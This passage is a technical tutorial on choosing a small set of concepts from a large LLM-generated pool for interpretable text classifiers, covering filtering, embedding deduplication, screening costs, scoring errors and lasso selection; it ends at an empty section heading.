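# How to Select a Few Concepts from a Large Pool Proposed by a Language Model

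## The selection problem and the terms it needs

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that predicts a label only from scores on human-readable properties, called concepts. For text, a concept is a plain-language statement that may be true of a given text, such as "complains about slow service". The model scores the text on every concept and then combines the scores, usually in a weighted sum. The scores are called a bottleneck because nothing else about the text reaches that last step. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the design for images in 2020, using concepts that experts wrote by hand. Language models now write the concepts, and a few prompts can produce hundreds for one task, which is more than people want to read, so someone has to select a few to keep.

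### From a review to a prediction

Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, built such classifiers for text and explained them with two restaurant reviews. One gives three stars, likes the food and the ambiance and finds the menu limited. The other gives five stars and likes everything, including the choice of dishes. Suppose the model knows only two concepts, atmosphere and food quality. Both reviews score +1 on both, so the model has to predict the same rating for both. A third concept, menu variety, pulls them apart:

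| Review | Atmosphere | Food quality | Menu variety | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good food and ambiance, limited menu | +1 | +1 | −1 | 3 |
| Everything excellent, wide choice | +1 | +1 | +1 | 5 |

The three middle columns form a small concept matrix, with one row per text and one column per concept. A linear layer multiplies each score in a row by its concept's weight and adds up the products. It has one weight per concept, or one per concept and class if there are several classes. This is ordinary linear regression for star ratings and logistic regression for a yes/no label, where the sum passes through an S-shaped function to give a probability.

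The news classifier in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) is an example of a finished model small enough to read in a minute. It uses ten yes/no concepts to sort articles into world, sports, business and science/technology. Sports terminology has the largest average weight (0.85), followed by financial terms (0.62), while references to the entertainment industry have very little (0.08). The classifier was 81.3% accurate, against 89.7% when the same language model classified the articles directly. On a harder task with seven emotions, the ten-concept approach scored slightly higher than direct classification (41.0% against 38.7%), but a gap that small means little with test sets of about 100 texts.

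### Three ways to get a concept score

The most direct way to score an input on a concept is to ask a language model. In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) asked a model questions such as "Does the input mention time?" and recorded 1 for yes and 0 for no. Finer scales also work. Ludan and colleagues let the model answer positive (+1), negative (−1), uncertain (0) or not applicable (0). *AutoQual* (2025), a system for judging the quality of reviews, has the model grade each property from 1 to 10.

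The answers are more trustworthy for some concepts than for others. When Ludan and colleagues had crowd workers score the same texts as GPT-4, the median correlation between their scores and GPT-4's was 0.81 for restaurant concepts and 0.32 for fake-news concepts. One of the fake-news concepts was "Fact Checking", which GPT-4 scored without any outside source to check against.

Scoring by embedding similarity takes much less computing time. An embedding model turns text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, embedded every concept and every text and used the dot product of the two vectors as the score. On DBpedia, a dataset of encyclopedia entries with 560,000 training texts, this took under two hours for 476 concepts, while an 8-billion-parameter language model took almost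 nine hours to label just 1,000 of those texts. Zheng, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification*, predict from such similarities alone, which suits tasks with too few labeled examples to train anything more. The drawback is that a similarity score doesn't establish whether a concept applies to a text. A score of 0.31 on "complains about slow service" may mean a mild complaint, or just a review that talks about waiters a lot.

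The remaining option is a trained detector, a smaller model that learns to reproduce scores from one of the other two methods, or from human labels, and then scores new texts with little compute. Benara and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, to answer all 674 of their questions in one pass. It gave the same yes or no as the large model 88.5% of the time. In *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) train a separate regression for each question on a language model's answers for about 100 texts, and count a predicted probability above a threshold as a yes. A detector can also have more than two possible outputs, as in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023), where the concept "Food" can be positive, negative or unknown. Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) use a small language model to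 supply the concept labels, so they need neither human labels nor a large model. Whatever the source of its training scores or labels, a detector also learns the mistakes in them.

Yes/no answers give columns of zeros and ones that a person can check against the text. Similarities and predicted probabilities give columns of graded values, which usually carry more information but are harder to check.

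### What a candidate pool looks like

The candidate pool is everything the language model proposed before any selection. Sun and colleagues prompted ChatGPT once per class and merged the answers, which gave 208 concepts for sentences from film reviews, 216 for news topics, 248 for Yelp reviews and 476 for the 14 classes of DBpedia. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) describes many existing text systems as relying on explicit inventories or on sets that a language model proposed.

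The Yelp pool contains "Unappetizing food", "Good breakfast options" and "Unattractive store layout", which are all sensible things to look for in a review. It also contains "Clean and inviting ambiance" and "Quiet and relaxing atmosphere", which are similar enough that the classifier may not need both.

Paraphrase is the most common defect. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, note that even "smoking status" has endless refinements and related concepts, such as whether a patient has quit, or substance use in general. In their experiment with clinical notes, the search kept returning variants of the smoking concept that were nearly indistinguishable in the data. Ludan and colleagues reviewed the concepts their system had accepted on six datasets and judged 25% of them redundant, even though the prompt had listed earlier concepts to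 prevent repetition and each new concept had passed an accuracy check. Those concepts came from GPT-4 in 2023, and a current model may well write a list with fewer redundancies. But Oda and colleagues still found many near-duplicates in 2026, using the small model GPT-4o-mini.

Other candidates restate the label. Wang, Xu and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement*, used the method of Ludan and colleagues to classify whether news items were about sports. The method kept the concept "mention of athlete or sports team", whose scores correlated 0.94 with the label. That concept alone reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.972, compared with 0.980 for the whole model. Such a classifier is accurate but explains nothing, because the language model is in effect answering the original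 question when it scores the concept. Some cases are less clear. On Yelp, Ludan and colleagues saw the error fall sharply once "Customer Recommendation" was added to the model, and it is debatable whether recommending a restaurant differs much from giving it many stars.

Other candidates are vague, such as "subtle irony" and "emotional inconsistency", which the same method produced for sarcasm. Wang and colleagues asked people to apply that model's concepts to the same 25 texts and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The average kappa was 0.27, compared with 0.69 for a rival set of concepts written as rules that a rater can apply step by step. A vague concept may still predict the label well, so a selection rule based only on accuracy will keep it, and the reader of the finished model will take its name to mean something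 other than what the scores record.

### Choosing k columns out of m

Take n texts and a pool of m candidates, so that the concept matrix has n rows and m columns. A selection rule is a procedure that picks a set S of columns. The budget k is the number of concepts allowed to stay. With an objective F that puts a number on the quality of a set, the problem reads:

maximize F(S) over all S ⊆ {1, …, m} with |S| ≤ k

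Methods differ mostly in the objective F. It may reward discriminativeness, which is how well the scores separate the labels. It may also reward coverage, for example how well the chosen concepts represent the rest of the pool, and penalize redundancy, which is the overlap among the chosen concepts. Only F uses the labels, so a method whose F ignores them can select concepts using unlabeled text. For any F, a concept's marginal gain is how much F increases when that concept is added to the set.

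Trying every set takes too long when the pool is large. With 300 candidates and a budget of 10, there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ sets of exactly ten, and a computer that fitted a million models per second would need about 44,000 years to try them all. Cleverer searches rule out many sets without fitting them, but they aren't guaranteed to rule out enough. When F is the fit of a linear regression, statisticians call the problem best-subset selection. It is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

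Selection is difficult only because the columns overlap. If no two concepts were correlated, each would contribute a fixed amount to the regression, and one could simply take the ten candidates most correlated with the label. But the pool is full of paraphrases, which are strongly correlated with each other.

Practical rules therefore only approximate the best set. *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (2026) describes a typical rule. Each step tries every remaining candidate and keeps the one that improves the prediction most, and the selection stops when no candidate helps or the budget runs out. Choosing ten concepts from 300 this way takes 2,955 model fits. *Concepts from Representations* (2026), a study on images, also selects concepts step by step, but its objective is how well the chosen concepts reconstruct the images' embeddings. Neither procedure is guaranteed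 to find the best set.

### Why so few

The main reason to keep the budget small is to limit reading effort. Oda and colleagues measure this effort as the number of questions a person must read to interpret a result. For example, a person who wants to see why two texts count as similar reads every question that got a yes for both. For a classifier, the equivalent measure is explanation length, the number of concepts a reader must consider to understand a prediction or a class. Ludan and colleagues worry that with too many concepts, users no longer understand how the model behaves in general, and they capped their models at 30 concepts.

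Selection can often shrink a large pool considerably before accuracy falls. In a regression task, predicting brain responses to stories, Benara and colleagues cut 674 questions to 29. For one of their subjects, the 29 still outperformed an older interpretable model with 985 features. On news topics, *AnyBottle* (2026) reaches a balanced accuracy of 90.36% with about 94 concepts, compared with 90.42% for a linear classifier on 31,477 features. Those features were not proposed in words but come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a language model's internal activity into many parts. The result still suggests that a topic classifier can do without most of a large vocabulary, although 94 concepts are a lot for a person to read.

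Two further reasons to keep the number of concepts small matter more to the builder than to the reader. First, every concept needs a score on every text. Sun and colleagues calculate that yes/no labeling of DBpedia would take 266,560,000 model calls. Second, every graded column is another possible source of information leakage, which means that the column carries information about the label that is unrelated to the concept's meaning.

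### A running example

Selection rules can disagree even with just five concepts and a star rating, as this example with invented numbers shows. The first table shows how each concept's scores correlate with the rating.

| Concept | Correlation with rating | R² alone |
|---|---|---|
| A "praises the food" | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| B "calls the food delicious" | 0.48 | 0.230 |
| C "describes friendly staff" | 0.30 | 0.090 |
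| D "lists several faults" | −0.24 | 0.058 |
| E "is long and detailed" | 0 | 0 |

R² is the share of the variation in the ratings that a linear regression accounts for. To compute it, add up the squared errors of the regression's predictions, divide by the squared errors one would make by predicting the average rating every time, and subtract the result from 1. Useless concepts give 0 and perfect prediction gives 1. With a single concept, R² is just the square of its correlation with the rating. With two concepts it also depends on how they correlate with each other:

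R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2 r₁ r₂ r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

In this formula, r₁ and r₂ are the two concepts' correlations with the rating, and r₁₂ is the correlation between them. The next table lists r₁₂ and the resulting R² for all ten pairs, along with the similarity of each pair's names as an embedding model might measure it.

| Pair | Correlation of scores | Similarity of names | R² of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
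| A, B | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.255 |
| A, C | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.313 |
| A, D | 0 | 0.30 | 0.308 |
| A, E | 0 | 0.30 | 0.250 |
| B, C | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.295 |
| B, D | 0 | 0.30 | 0.288 |
| B, E | 0 | 0.30 | 0.230 |
| C, D | 0 | 0.30 | 0.148 |
| C, E | 0 | 0.30 | 0.090 |
| D, E | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.375 |

A and B are the two best concepts on their own, but they make a poor pair. For them the formula gives (0.250 + 0.230 − 0.432) / 0.19, or 0.255. Once A is in the model, the marginal gain of B is only 0.005, because the reviews that praise the food are mostly the same ones that call it delicious.

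The best pair consists of the two concepts that look worst alone. Long reviews list more faults because they mention more of everything, which weakens the link between faults and rating. A regression with both columns puts a negative weight on faults and a positive weight of nearly the same size on length, so in effect it measures how many faults a review lists for its length. Statisticians use the term "suppressor" for a column like E, which is worthless alone but removes noise from another column. A reader may still not want this pair, because "Is long and detailed" gets a large positive weight although long reviews are no more favorable than short ones. Anyone who reads the weights one at a time will draw the wrong conclusion.

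The two middle columns of the table correspond to two kinds of redundancy, overlap in the meaning of the names and overlap in the texts the concepts apply to. The two agree for A and B. They disagree for D and E, whose names have little in common but whose scores rise and fall almost together, and for A and C, whose names are fairly similar but whose scores are nearly unrelated.

Some text systems don't start from a finished pool. Butler and colleagues have the language model rewrite its list of ten concepts after each round of errors, and Feng and colleagues swap one concept at a time and never score a full pool. Both still have to decide in each round which concepts to keep. With a fixed pool, the natural order is to filter out the candidates that should be excluded under any selection rule, apply a rule to the rest, and then settle the budget. The last steps are to compare the selection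 with the results of other rules and to test whether the selected concepts hold up on new data.

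## Filtering, deduplicating and screening the candidates

Candidates that restate the label, repeat another concept or apply to almost no text should be removed, whatever selection rule is used later. Removing them early also avoids having to score them. Checks on the wording come first because they need only the list of concepts.

### Rule-based filters

The best-known filters come from work on images. Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, asked GPT-3 for the typical features of each class and put the answers through five filters, whose cutoffs they found mainly by trial and error. Two of the filters use cosine similarity, the dot product of two embeddings after scaling both to length 1. It is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones. Another two use CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in the same space.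 On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, the filters cut 177 candidates to 142:

| Filter | Removes a concept if | Removed from CIFAR-10 | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | it has more than 30 characters | 3, such as "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| Class names | its cosine similarity to a class name is above 0.85 | 10, such as "a cat" and "vehicle" | 164 |
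| Duplicates | its cosine similarity to a concept already kept is above 0.9 | 10, such as "4 wheels" and "the ocean" | 154 |
| Presence | its five highest CLIP scores average below 0.25 | 7, such as "legs" and "passengers" | 147 |
| Detector quality | its trained detector matches CLIP's scores too poorly (below 0.45) | 5, such as "a wheel" | 142 |

The filters made almost no difference to accuracy, which was 86.26% with all five and 86.56% with none, but they did change the explanations. Without filters, the three largest weights for the class "automobile" belonged to "cars", "car" and "a car". On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, switching off the duplicate filter increased the number of concepts the most, from 4,380 to 6,515. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies the first three filters with the same cutoffs. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they reduce the average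 number of concepts per class from 26.42 to 17.49.

For text, the length rule needs the most adjustment. "Complains about slow service" has 28 characters and would just pass, but many useful text concepts are longer. A precise definition also helps raters agree, so it makes more sense to limit only the length of the name. A long name is often a sign of a different fault, which is that the concept combines two conditions. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, noticed that their language model tended to join two conditions when asked for questions that separate one group of texts from another, so they told it to avoid "and" and "or". A filter can look for the same two words.

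Searching for label names is easy but catches only the obvious cases. Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, another study on images, discard every concept that contains a class name, ignoring capitals. In a sports-news task, this would remove the leaky concept "mention of athlete or sports team" but keep "mention of an athlete". It can also remove too much, since a search for the label "art" matches "has a party room". Star ratings have no label name to search for, so a concept like "Customer Recommendation" passes. Ludan and colleagues judged 15% of their system's concepts to be leaky and concluded that it needed further filters. Once the concepts have been scored, one such filter is to list those that correlate most strongly with the label and read them. The sports concept, with its correlation of 0.94, would be at the top. A person still has to decide which ones to remove,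 because a good concept can also be a strong predictor.

The remaining rule is to drop concepts that are almost never or almost always true. Such a concept can't separate many texts, and a weight estimated from five positive examples is mostly noise. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) has a language model write principles such as "select the more polite output" to explain which of two answers people preferred. By default, it discards any principle relevant to less than 10% of the comparisons.

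That cutoff is too strict for some tasks. Suppose 1% of restaurant reviews mention food poisoning, and their ratings lie two standard deviations below the average. The correlation with the rating is then about −0.20, close to that of "lists several faults" in the running example (−0.24). A minimum number of positive texts, say 20 or 30, is a better rule than a percentage because the problem is having too few examples.

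A low count can also mean that the scorer fails to recognize the concept. The presence filter removed "legs" from the CIFAR-10 concepts, although the dataset has many pictures of horses and deer. Oikarinen and colleagues note that CLIP gives low scores on pictures with such low resolution. With text, a concept that never gets a yes may just need better wording, so reading the list before deleting anything can help.

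### Deduplication by embedding

The usual procedure is to embed every concept, compute the cosine similarity of every pair, and go down the list, keeping a concept only if its similarity to each one already kept is below a threshold. A pool of 300 candidates has 44,850 pairs, which a laptop can compare in well under a second. Wang and Paschke set the threshold at 0.9 and keep the earlier concept of a similar pair.

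Sun, Huang and colleagues do the same for text in their system CQG-MBQA, which describes a text by the answers to thousands of yes/no questions about it. They sorted 6.8 million texts into 5,000 clusters and had a language model write ten questions per cluster, each meant to have the answer yes for texts in the cluster and no for other texts. They took up to four good questions from each cluster and dropped any whose similarity to an earlier question was above 0.8. This left 9,614 questions out of a possible 20,000.

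In the running example, a threshold of 0.9 removes only "calls the food delicious" (B), because its name has a similarity of 0.95 to "praises the food" (A). No other pair of names has a similarity close to 0.9.

The result depends on the order of the list. If the language model had written B first, deduplication would have removed A instead. The best partner for B among the two remaining favorable concepts is "describes friendly staff" (C), and together they give an R² of 0.295, compared with 0.313 for A and C. The loss is small here because A and B are nearly equal, but two paraphrases can differ a lot in how clearly they are worded. Oda and colleagues avoid this dependence on order by first testing each question on ten texts and giving priority to the better one.

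The order in which the procedure considers concepts can also change how many it keeps. Suppose "slow or rude service" has a similarity of 0.92 to both "slow service" and "rude service", which have a similarity of 0.85 to each other. If "slow service" comes first, the procedure keeps it, drops "slow or rude service" and keeps "rude service". If "slow or rude service" comes first, the procedure drops the other two, and the classifier can no longer distinguish slow service from rude service.

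Recording how many duplicates each remaining concept had is useful because some methods that work without labels rank concepts by how often they recur in the pool.

Another approach is to list the earlier concepts in each prompt so that the language model doesn't repeat them. This isn't enough by itself, since Ludan and colleagues did it and still got redundant concepts. Wang and Paschke combine it with the embedding check, which they run afterwards.

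### Clusters and merged concepts

An alternative to comparing pairs is to sort the pool into clusters and keep one candidate from each. Findeis and colleagues use k-means, an algorithm that divides the embeddings into a preset number of clusters, and pick one principle at random from each cluster. They warn against using too few clusters, because a good principle that isn't picked is never tested. With more clusters, duplicates survive and the list needs another round of filtering. For this they offer an optional step that ranks the principles by how well they reproduce people's choices, clusters the top ones and keeps the best from each cluster.

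In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) object to k-means for this purpose because it requires the number of clusters in advance, and nobody knows how many distinct ideas the pool contains. If the number is too small, k-means groups unrelated principles together. They use hierarchical clustering instead, which starts with each item in its own group and merges the most similar groups until no two are similar enough. The user sets the similarity threshold, as in the pairwise procedure, and the threshold and the data determine the number of clusters. This method seems better for concepts too, because an unusual concept can remain in a cluster of its own.

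Bell and colleagues average the embeddings in a cluster, take the five principles closest to that average and have GPT-4.1 summarize them, rather than choosing one representative. The summary can be worded better than any of the originals, and it doesn't depend on the order of the list. But it is a new concept, so scores collected for the originals don't carry over to it. It may also be broader than any of them or a compound such as "slow or rude service", so the filters should run again on merged concepts.

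Clusters can also chain. Under a rule that merges any two concepts above a similarity threshold, "slow service" may join "long wait for the food", which joins "long wait for a table", which joins "hard to get a reservation", although the first and last have little in common. Two concepts that each have a cosine similarity of 0.9 to a third may have a similarity of only 0.62 to each other, and with one more link the similarity between the ends can fall to 0.22. *Graph Integrated Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025), on medical images, states its merging rule in this pairwise form. The standard remedy is complete linkage, which merges two clusters only if every pair of concepts across them passes the threshold.

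### What similar names can hide

Embeddings place texts about the same subject close together, even when the texts say opposite things. "Describes friendly staff" and "describes unfriendly staff" differ by only one word, so their similarity can easily exceed that of two real paraphrases. Sun, Huang and colleagues give an example of two sentences, one saying that most people like Apple and one saying that they don't, which methods based on averaging word vectors can barely distinguish. Newer embedding models take context into account and do better, but they may still place opposites close together.

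Merging opposite concepts can be harmful, depending on the answer scale. On Ludan and colleagues' scale, where a text can score +1, −1 or 0, the single concept "staff friendliness" covers both ends, so a separate concept for unfriendly staff is redundant. With yes/no answers, removing "unfriendly staff" loses information, because the classifier can no longer distinguish a review that complains about the staff from one that doesn't mention them.

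A duplicate filter can also remove phrases that add useful detail to a more general one. In the CIFAR-10 example, it removed "a large boxy body" and "a large, muscular body" because each was too similar to "a large body". A boxy body suggests a truck and a muscular one suggests a horse, so the filter kept only the uninformative phrase of the three.

Paraphrases can fall below the threshold. "Complains about slow service" and "had to wait forty minutes for a drink" share no important word, and an embedding model may give them a similarity score well below 0.9. Lowering the threshold enough to catch such pairs would also merge many concepts that are merely related.

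An entailment test can separate these cases. It uses a natural language inference model to estimate whether one statement follows from or contradicts another. Two paraphrases follow from each other, a refinement implies the general concept but not the reverse, and opposites contradict each other. Oda and colleagues turn their questions into statements and use such a model to link each specific question to the general one it implies, so that a person can read the general question instead. They still deduplicate by cosine similarity, but one could use entailment for that too. To reduce the number of comparisons, one can run the model only on pairs whose similarity exceeds a low threshold, such as 0.6. A pool of 300 short phrases also fits into one prompt, so a current language model can propose groups for a person to check.

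No method will divide a pool into completely separate concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a library of 33,732 concepts left after deduplication, and describes some overlap and hierarchy among them as unavoidable.

Names also don't show whether the scores overlap. "Lists several faults" (D) and "is long and detailed" (E) both survive, although their scores correlate at 0.92. Deduplicating on the scores with a cutoff of 0.9 would remove one of D and E, the best pair in the example, and keep both A and B, whose correlation of 0.90 is not above the cutoff. It is therefore safer to leave overlap in the scores to the selection rule, which can take the label into account, and to measure the remaining overlap afterwards.

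### Setting the threshold

Published thresholds differ, and they don't transfer well:

| System | Input | Threshold | Which concept stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oikarinen and colleagues | Images | 0.9 | The earlier one |
| Wang and Paschke | Images | 0.9 | The earlier one |
| Sun, Huang and colleagues | Text | 0.8 | The earlier one |
| Oda and colleagues | Text | 0.8 | The better one on ten test texts |

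Sun, Huang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.925 when they tried a different way of generating questions, which left 10,654 questions. When Oda and colleagues rebuilt CQG-MBQA for comparison, with 5,000 clusters and the same threshold of 0.8, they got 16,419 questions instead of 9,614. Even a single study can use different thresholds for treating two concepts as the same. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* removes duplicates within a pool only above 0.9, but counts concepts from two different pools as a match above 0.75.

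Part of the reason is that embedding models produce similarity scores in different ranges. One model may give two unrelated phrases a similarity of 0.1, while another gives them 0.6. If every concept begins with "Does the review mention", the shared words also raise all the similarities, so it helps to remove such openings before embedding.

The reliable way to choose a threshold is to sort all pairs by similarity, read about 20 from each band (0.70 to 0.75, 0.75 to 0.80 and so on), and mark whether each pair is the same concept. Nearly all pairs in the highest band will be real duplicates, and the share drops in lower bands. The threshold belongs where the share becomes too low to accept. Reading 120 pairs takes perhaps 15 minutes and also shows whether opposites are a problem in the pool.

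The right deduplication threshold depends on the selection step that follows. If that step handles overlap, for instance with an L1 penalty, a high threshold is the cautious choice, because selection can still drop a surviving duplicate but can't recover a wrongly deleted concept. If the next step only ranks concepts one by one, duplicates will end up in the final model, so the threshold should be lower.

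### The cost of scoring, and a cheaper first pass

Checking the candidates' wording costs almost nothing, but scoring them is expensive because 300 candidates and 5,000 texts require 1.5 million judgments. Ludan and colleagues used only 250 training texts for most of their datasets because of the price of GPT-4 calls, and Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues call this the main limitation of that approach. Sun, Huang and colleagues estimated that answering 10,000 questions about each of 8.8 million articles would cost $244,551 with GPT-4o-mini and over $7 million with GPT-4o, at 2024 prices.

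The simplest way to reduce the number of judgments is to screen the candidates on a sample of the texts. Scoring all 300 candidates on 500 texts takes 150,000 judgments, and scoring the best 30 on the other 4,500 texts takes 135,000. The total is 285,000, which is 81% fewer than scoring all 300 on all 5,000 texts. If the filters and deduplication have already reduced the pool to 200, the total drops to 235,000.

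Putting several concepts into one prompt saves more because the model reads each text fewer times. Sun, Huang and colleagues put 20 questions in each prompt, which would turn 285,000 judgments into about 14,000 calls. However, one answer may influence the next. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge this risk but still test several principles per prompt because their results looked reliable enough.

A trained detector is the better option when there are millions of texts. Sun, Huang and colleagues trained theirs on 1,000 articles per question, and using it reduced the estimated cost for the same 8.8 million articles to $41. The effort of training a detector is harder to justify for a classifier with ten concepts and 5,000 texts.

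Feng and colleagues object more fundamentally to scoring a fixed pool. You need hundreds or thousands of concepts in the pool to be reasonably sure of including the relevant ones, and most of the money is then spent on concepts that the final model doesn't use. Their own method replaces one concept at a time, so the number of calls is roughly the number of texts times the number of concepts in the model times the number of rounds. With 5,000 texts, ten concepts and their usual five rounds, that is about 250,000 calls, each covering a whole batch of proposed concepts. This is far fewer than 1.5 million single judgments, but it's no cheaper than scoring a screened pool, especially if that is also done in batches. The advantage of their search is that it can find concepts outside the pool.

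The sample for screening should contain enough texts from every class. Wang and Paschke draw a balanced sample of no more than 15,000 images, with a minimum number per class (30, for example). Text with a rare label needs the same precaution. If 2% of the messages are complaints, a random sample of 500 has only about ten.

### Ranking concepts one at a time

Screening needs a score for each concept. The simplest is the absolute value of the concept's correlation with the label, so concepts that predict bad ratings count as much as those that predict good ones.

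An alternative is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the concept reduces uncertainty about the label. For a concept X and a label Y it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

where the sum runs over all combinations of values. The result is 0 if the two are independent and at most 1 bit for a yes/no concept. Unlike correlation, mutual information also responds to relationships that aren't straight lines. Suppose 60% of the worst reviews are long, 30% of the middling ones and 60% of the best, with equal numbers of each. Length then has no correlation with the rating, but its mutual information is 0.06 bits. A linear regression on the stars can't use that pattern, while a classifier with separate weights for each class can. So the score should suit the model that comes after it.

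Some systems use rougher scores. Sun, Huang and colleagues test a question on five texts from its own cluster and five from elsewhere. The score is the share of yes answers inside the cluster minus the share outside. This takes ten judgments per concept and no labels, but a single answer moves the score by 0.2. If the true shares are 80% inside and 20% outside, the score will typically be off by about 0.25. It is accurate enough to remove failures but too coarse to rank decent concepts.

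With 500 texts, the standard error of a small correlation is about 0.045, and the highest correlation among 300 useless concepts would be roughly 0.13 by chance. This is why one keeps 30 concepts when the final model needs only ten. A good concept whose correlation happened to be low in the sample is still likely to be among the 30.

The bigger weakness of single-concept scores is that they ignore overlap. In the running example, the top two concepts are A and B, with a joint R² of only 0.255. Mutual information has the same problem, since it also scores each concept separately. Deduplicating first removes B, so the top two become A and C, with a joint R² of 0.313. Neither ranking selects D and E. E has a correlation of 0, so any screen would remove it among the first, and no selection rule could then recover the pair. A looser cutoff reduces such losses but doesn't rule them out.

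### How scoring errors change the ranking

All of this assumes the scores are right. Suppose a yes/no concept is true of half the texts, and the language model gives the wrong answer with probability e, regardless of the text. Code yes as +1 and no as −1. A text whose true value is x then gets an average score of (1 − e)x − ex = (1 − 2e)x. The errors multiply the covariance with the label by 1 − 2e but don't change the spread of the scores, so the correlation is also multiplied by 1 − 2e.

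This is enough to reverse a ranking. With an error of 25%, A's correlation falls from 0.50 to 0.25. With an error of 2%, C's falls from 0.30 to 0.288, so C now ranks higher. The screen therefore favors concepts that are easy to score. This is partly good, because a concept that the model can't score reliably is of little use in the classifier. But a low rank may also be due to an unclear question, and rewording the question might raise it.

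Differences of this size occur within a pool. When Ludan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with crowd workers, the median rate of exact agreement for restaurant concepts was 89.3%, but the average was 82.4%, so agreement was much lower for some concepts than for the typical one. For fake news, the median was 54.9%. Their scale has more than two answers, so these figures don't translate directly into e.

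For rare concepts the damage is greater than 1 − 2e. If p is the share of texts for which the concept is true and q the share that the model marks as true, the factor becomes

(1 − 2e) × √( p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)) )

If a concept is true of 5% of the texts and the error rate is 5%, then q is 9.5%, half of all yes answers are wrong, and the correlation falls by a third instead of a tenth. Overall accuracy can be high even when many yes answers are wrong. Sun, Huang and colleagues' detector agreed with the language model on 96% of all answers, but on only 74% of the detector's yes answers.

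Errors also make paraphrases look more useful than they are. Suppose A, B and C are each true of half the texts, with an independent error of 10% in every column. Adding B to A raises R² by 0.035, compared with 0.005 when the scores were perfect, because a second noisy reading of the same property averages out some of the errors. The gain from C falls from 0.063 to 0.046. Under a selection rule based only on fit, B will look almost as good as C. This is another reason to remove paraphrases by name before applying any rule to the scores, and to spend the money on scoring A more carefully instead.

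The calculation does not hold when the errors depend on the label. A language model may mark a review as "describes friendly staff" simply because the review is enthusiastic. Such errors can raise the correlation instead of lowering it, so the concept ranks higher than it should. Comparing the scores with human answers reveals both kinds of error. Checking 50 texts for each of 30 surviving concepts takes 1,500 human judgments. Fifty texts per concept are enough to distinguish an error rate of 25% from 2%, but not 10% from 5%.

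## Selecting with an L1 penalty

Unlike a one-by-one ranking, a model fitted on all the remaining candidates accounts for overlap between them. Adding an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, sets many of the weights to exactly zero. The concepts with nonzero weights form the selection. Robert Tibshirani introduced this method for linear regression in 1996 and named it the lasso.

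### The objective

Let xᵢⱼ be the score of text i on concept j, and code a yes/no label yᵢ as 1 or −1. The fit looks for an intercept b and weights wⱼ that

minimize (1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(b + Σⱼ wⱼxᵢⱼ))) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

The first term is the ordinary logistic loss, which is small when the model gives the correct labels a high probability. The second is the L1 penalty, and λ is its price. At λ = 0 this is plain logistic regression. If λ is high enough, every weight is zero and the model predicts the same probability for every text. For star ratings, squared loss takes the place of logistic loss:

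minimize (1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − b − Σⱼ wⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

Penalty values don't carry over between programs. The Python library scikit-learn, for instance, sets the logistic penalty through a parameter C that equals 1/(nλ), so a larger C means a weaker penalty.

Both problems are convex, so a solver can find the optimum even with hundreds of candidates, which is not guaranteed for best-subset selection. But the L1 optimum is the best compromise between fit and total weight, and the concepts it selects may not be the best set of k.

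### Why weights reach exactly zero

The mechanism is easiest to see with squared loss, standardized columns and no correlation between concepts. The problem then splits into one small problem per concept, which is to minimize ½(w − r)² + λ|w|, where r is the concept's correlation with the label. The solution is known as soft-thresholding:

w = r − λ if r > λ, w = r + λ if r < −λ, and w = 0 otherwise

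Raising a weight from zero to a tiny value ε improves the fit by about |r|ε and adds λε to the penalty. If |r| is below λ, the added penalty exceeds the improvement, so the weight stays at zero. A squared penalty, (λ/2)w², adds only (λ/2)ε², which is less than the improvement when ε is small enough. Every concept with a nonzero correlation therefore gets a nonzero weight, r/(1 + λ).

If three concepts are uncorrelated with each other and their correlations with the target are 0.50, 0.30 and −0.24, an L1 penalty of 0.25 gives them weights of 0.25, 0.05 and 0. A squared penalty of the same size gives 0.40, 0.24 and −0.19.

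Logistic loss has a similar threshold. A concept stays out of the model as long as the average product of its score and the model's current error is no larger than λ. Before any concept has entered, the error is the label minus the average label. If half the texts have a positive label, the 0/1 label has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a standardized concept whose correlation with the label is 0.50 enters once λ falls below 0.25.

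### Standardizing the columns

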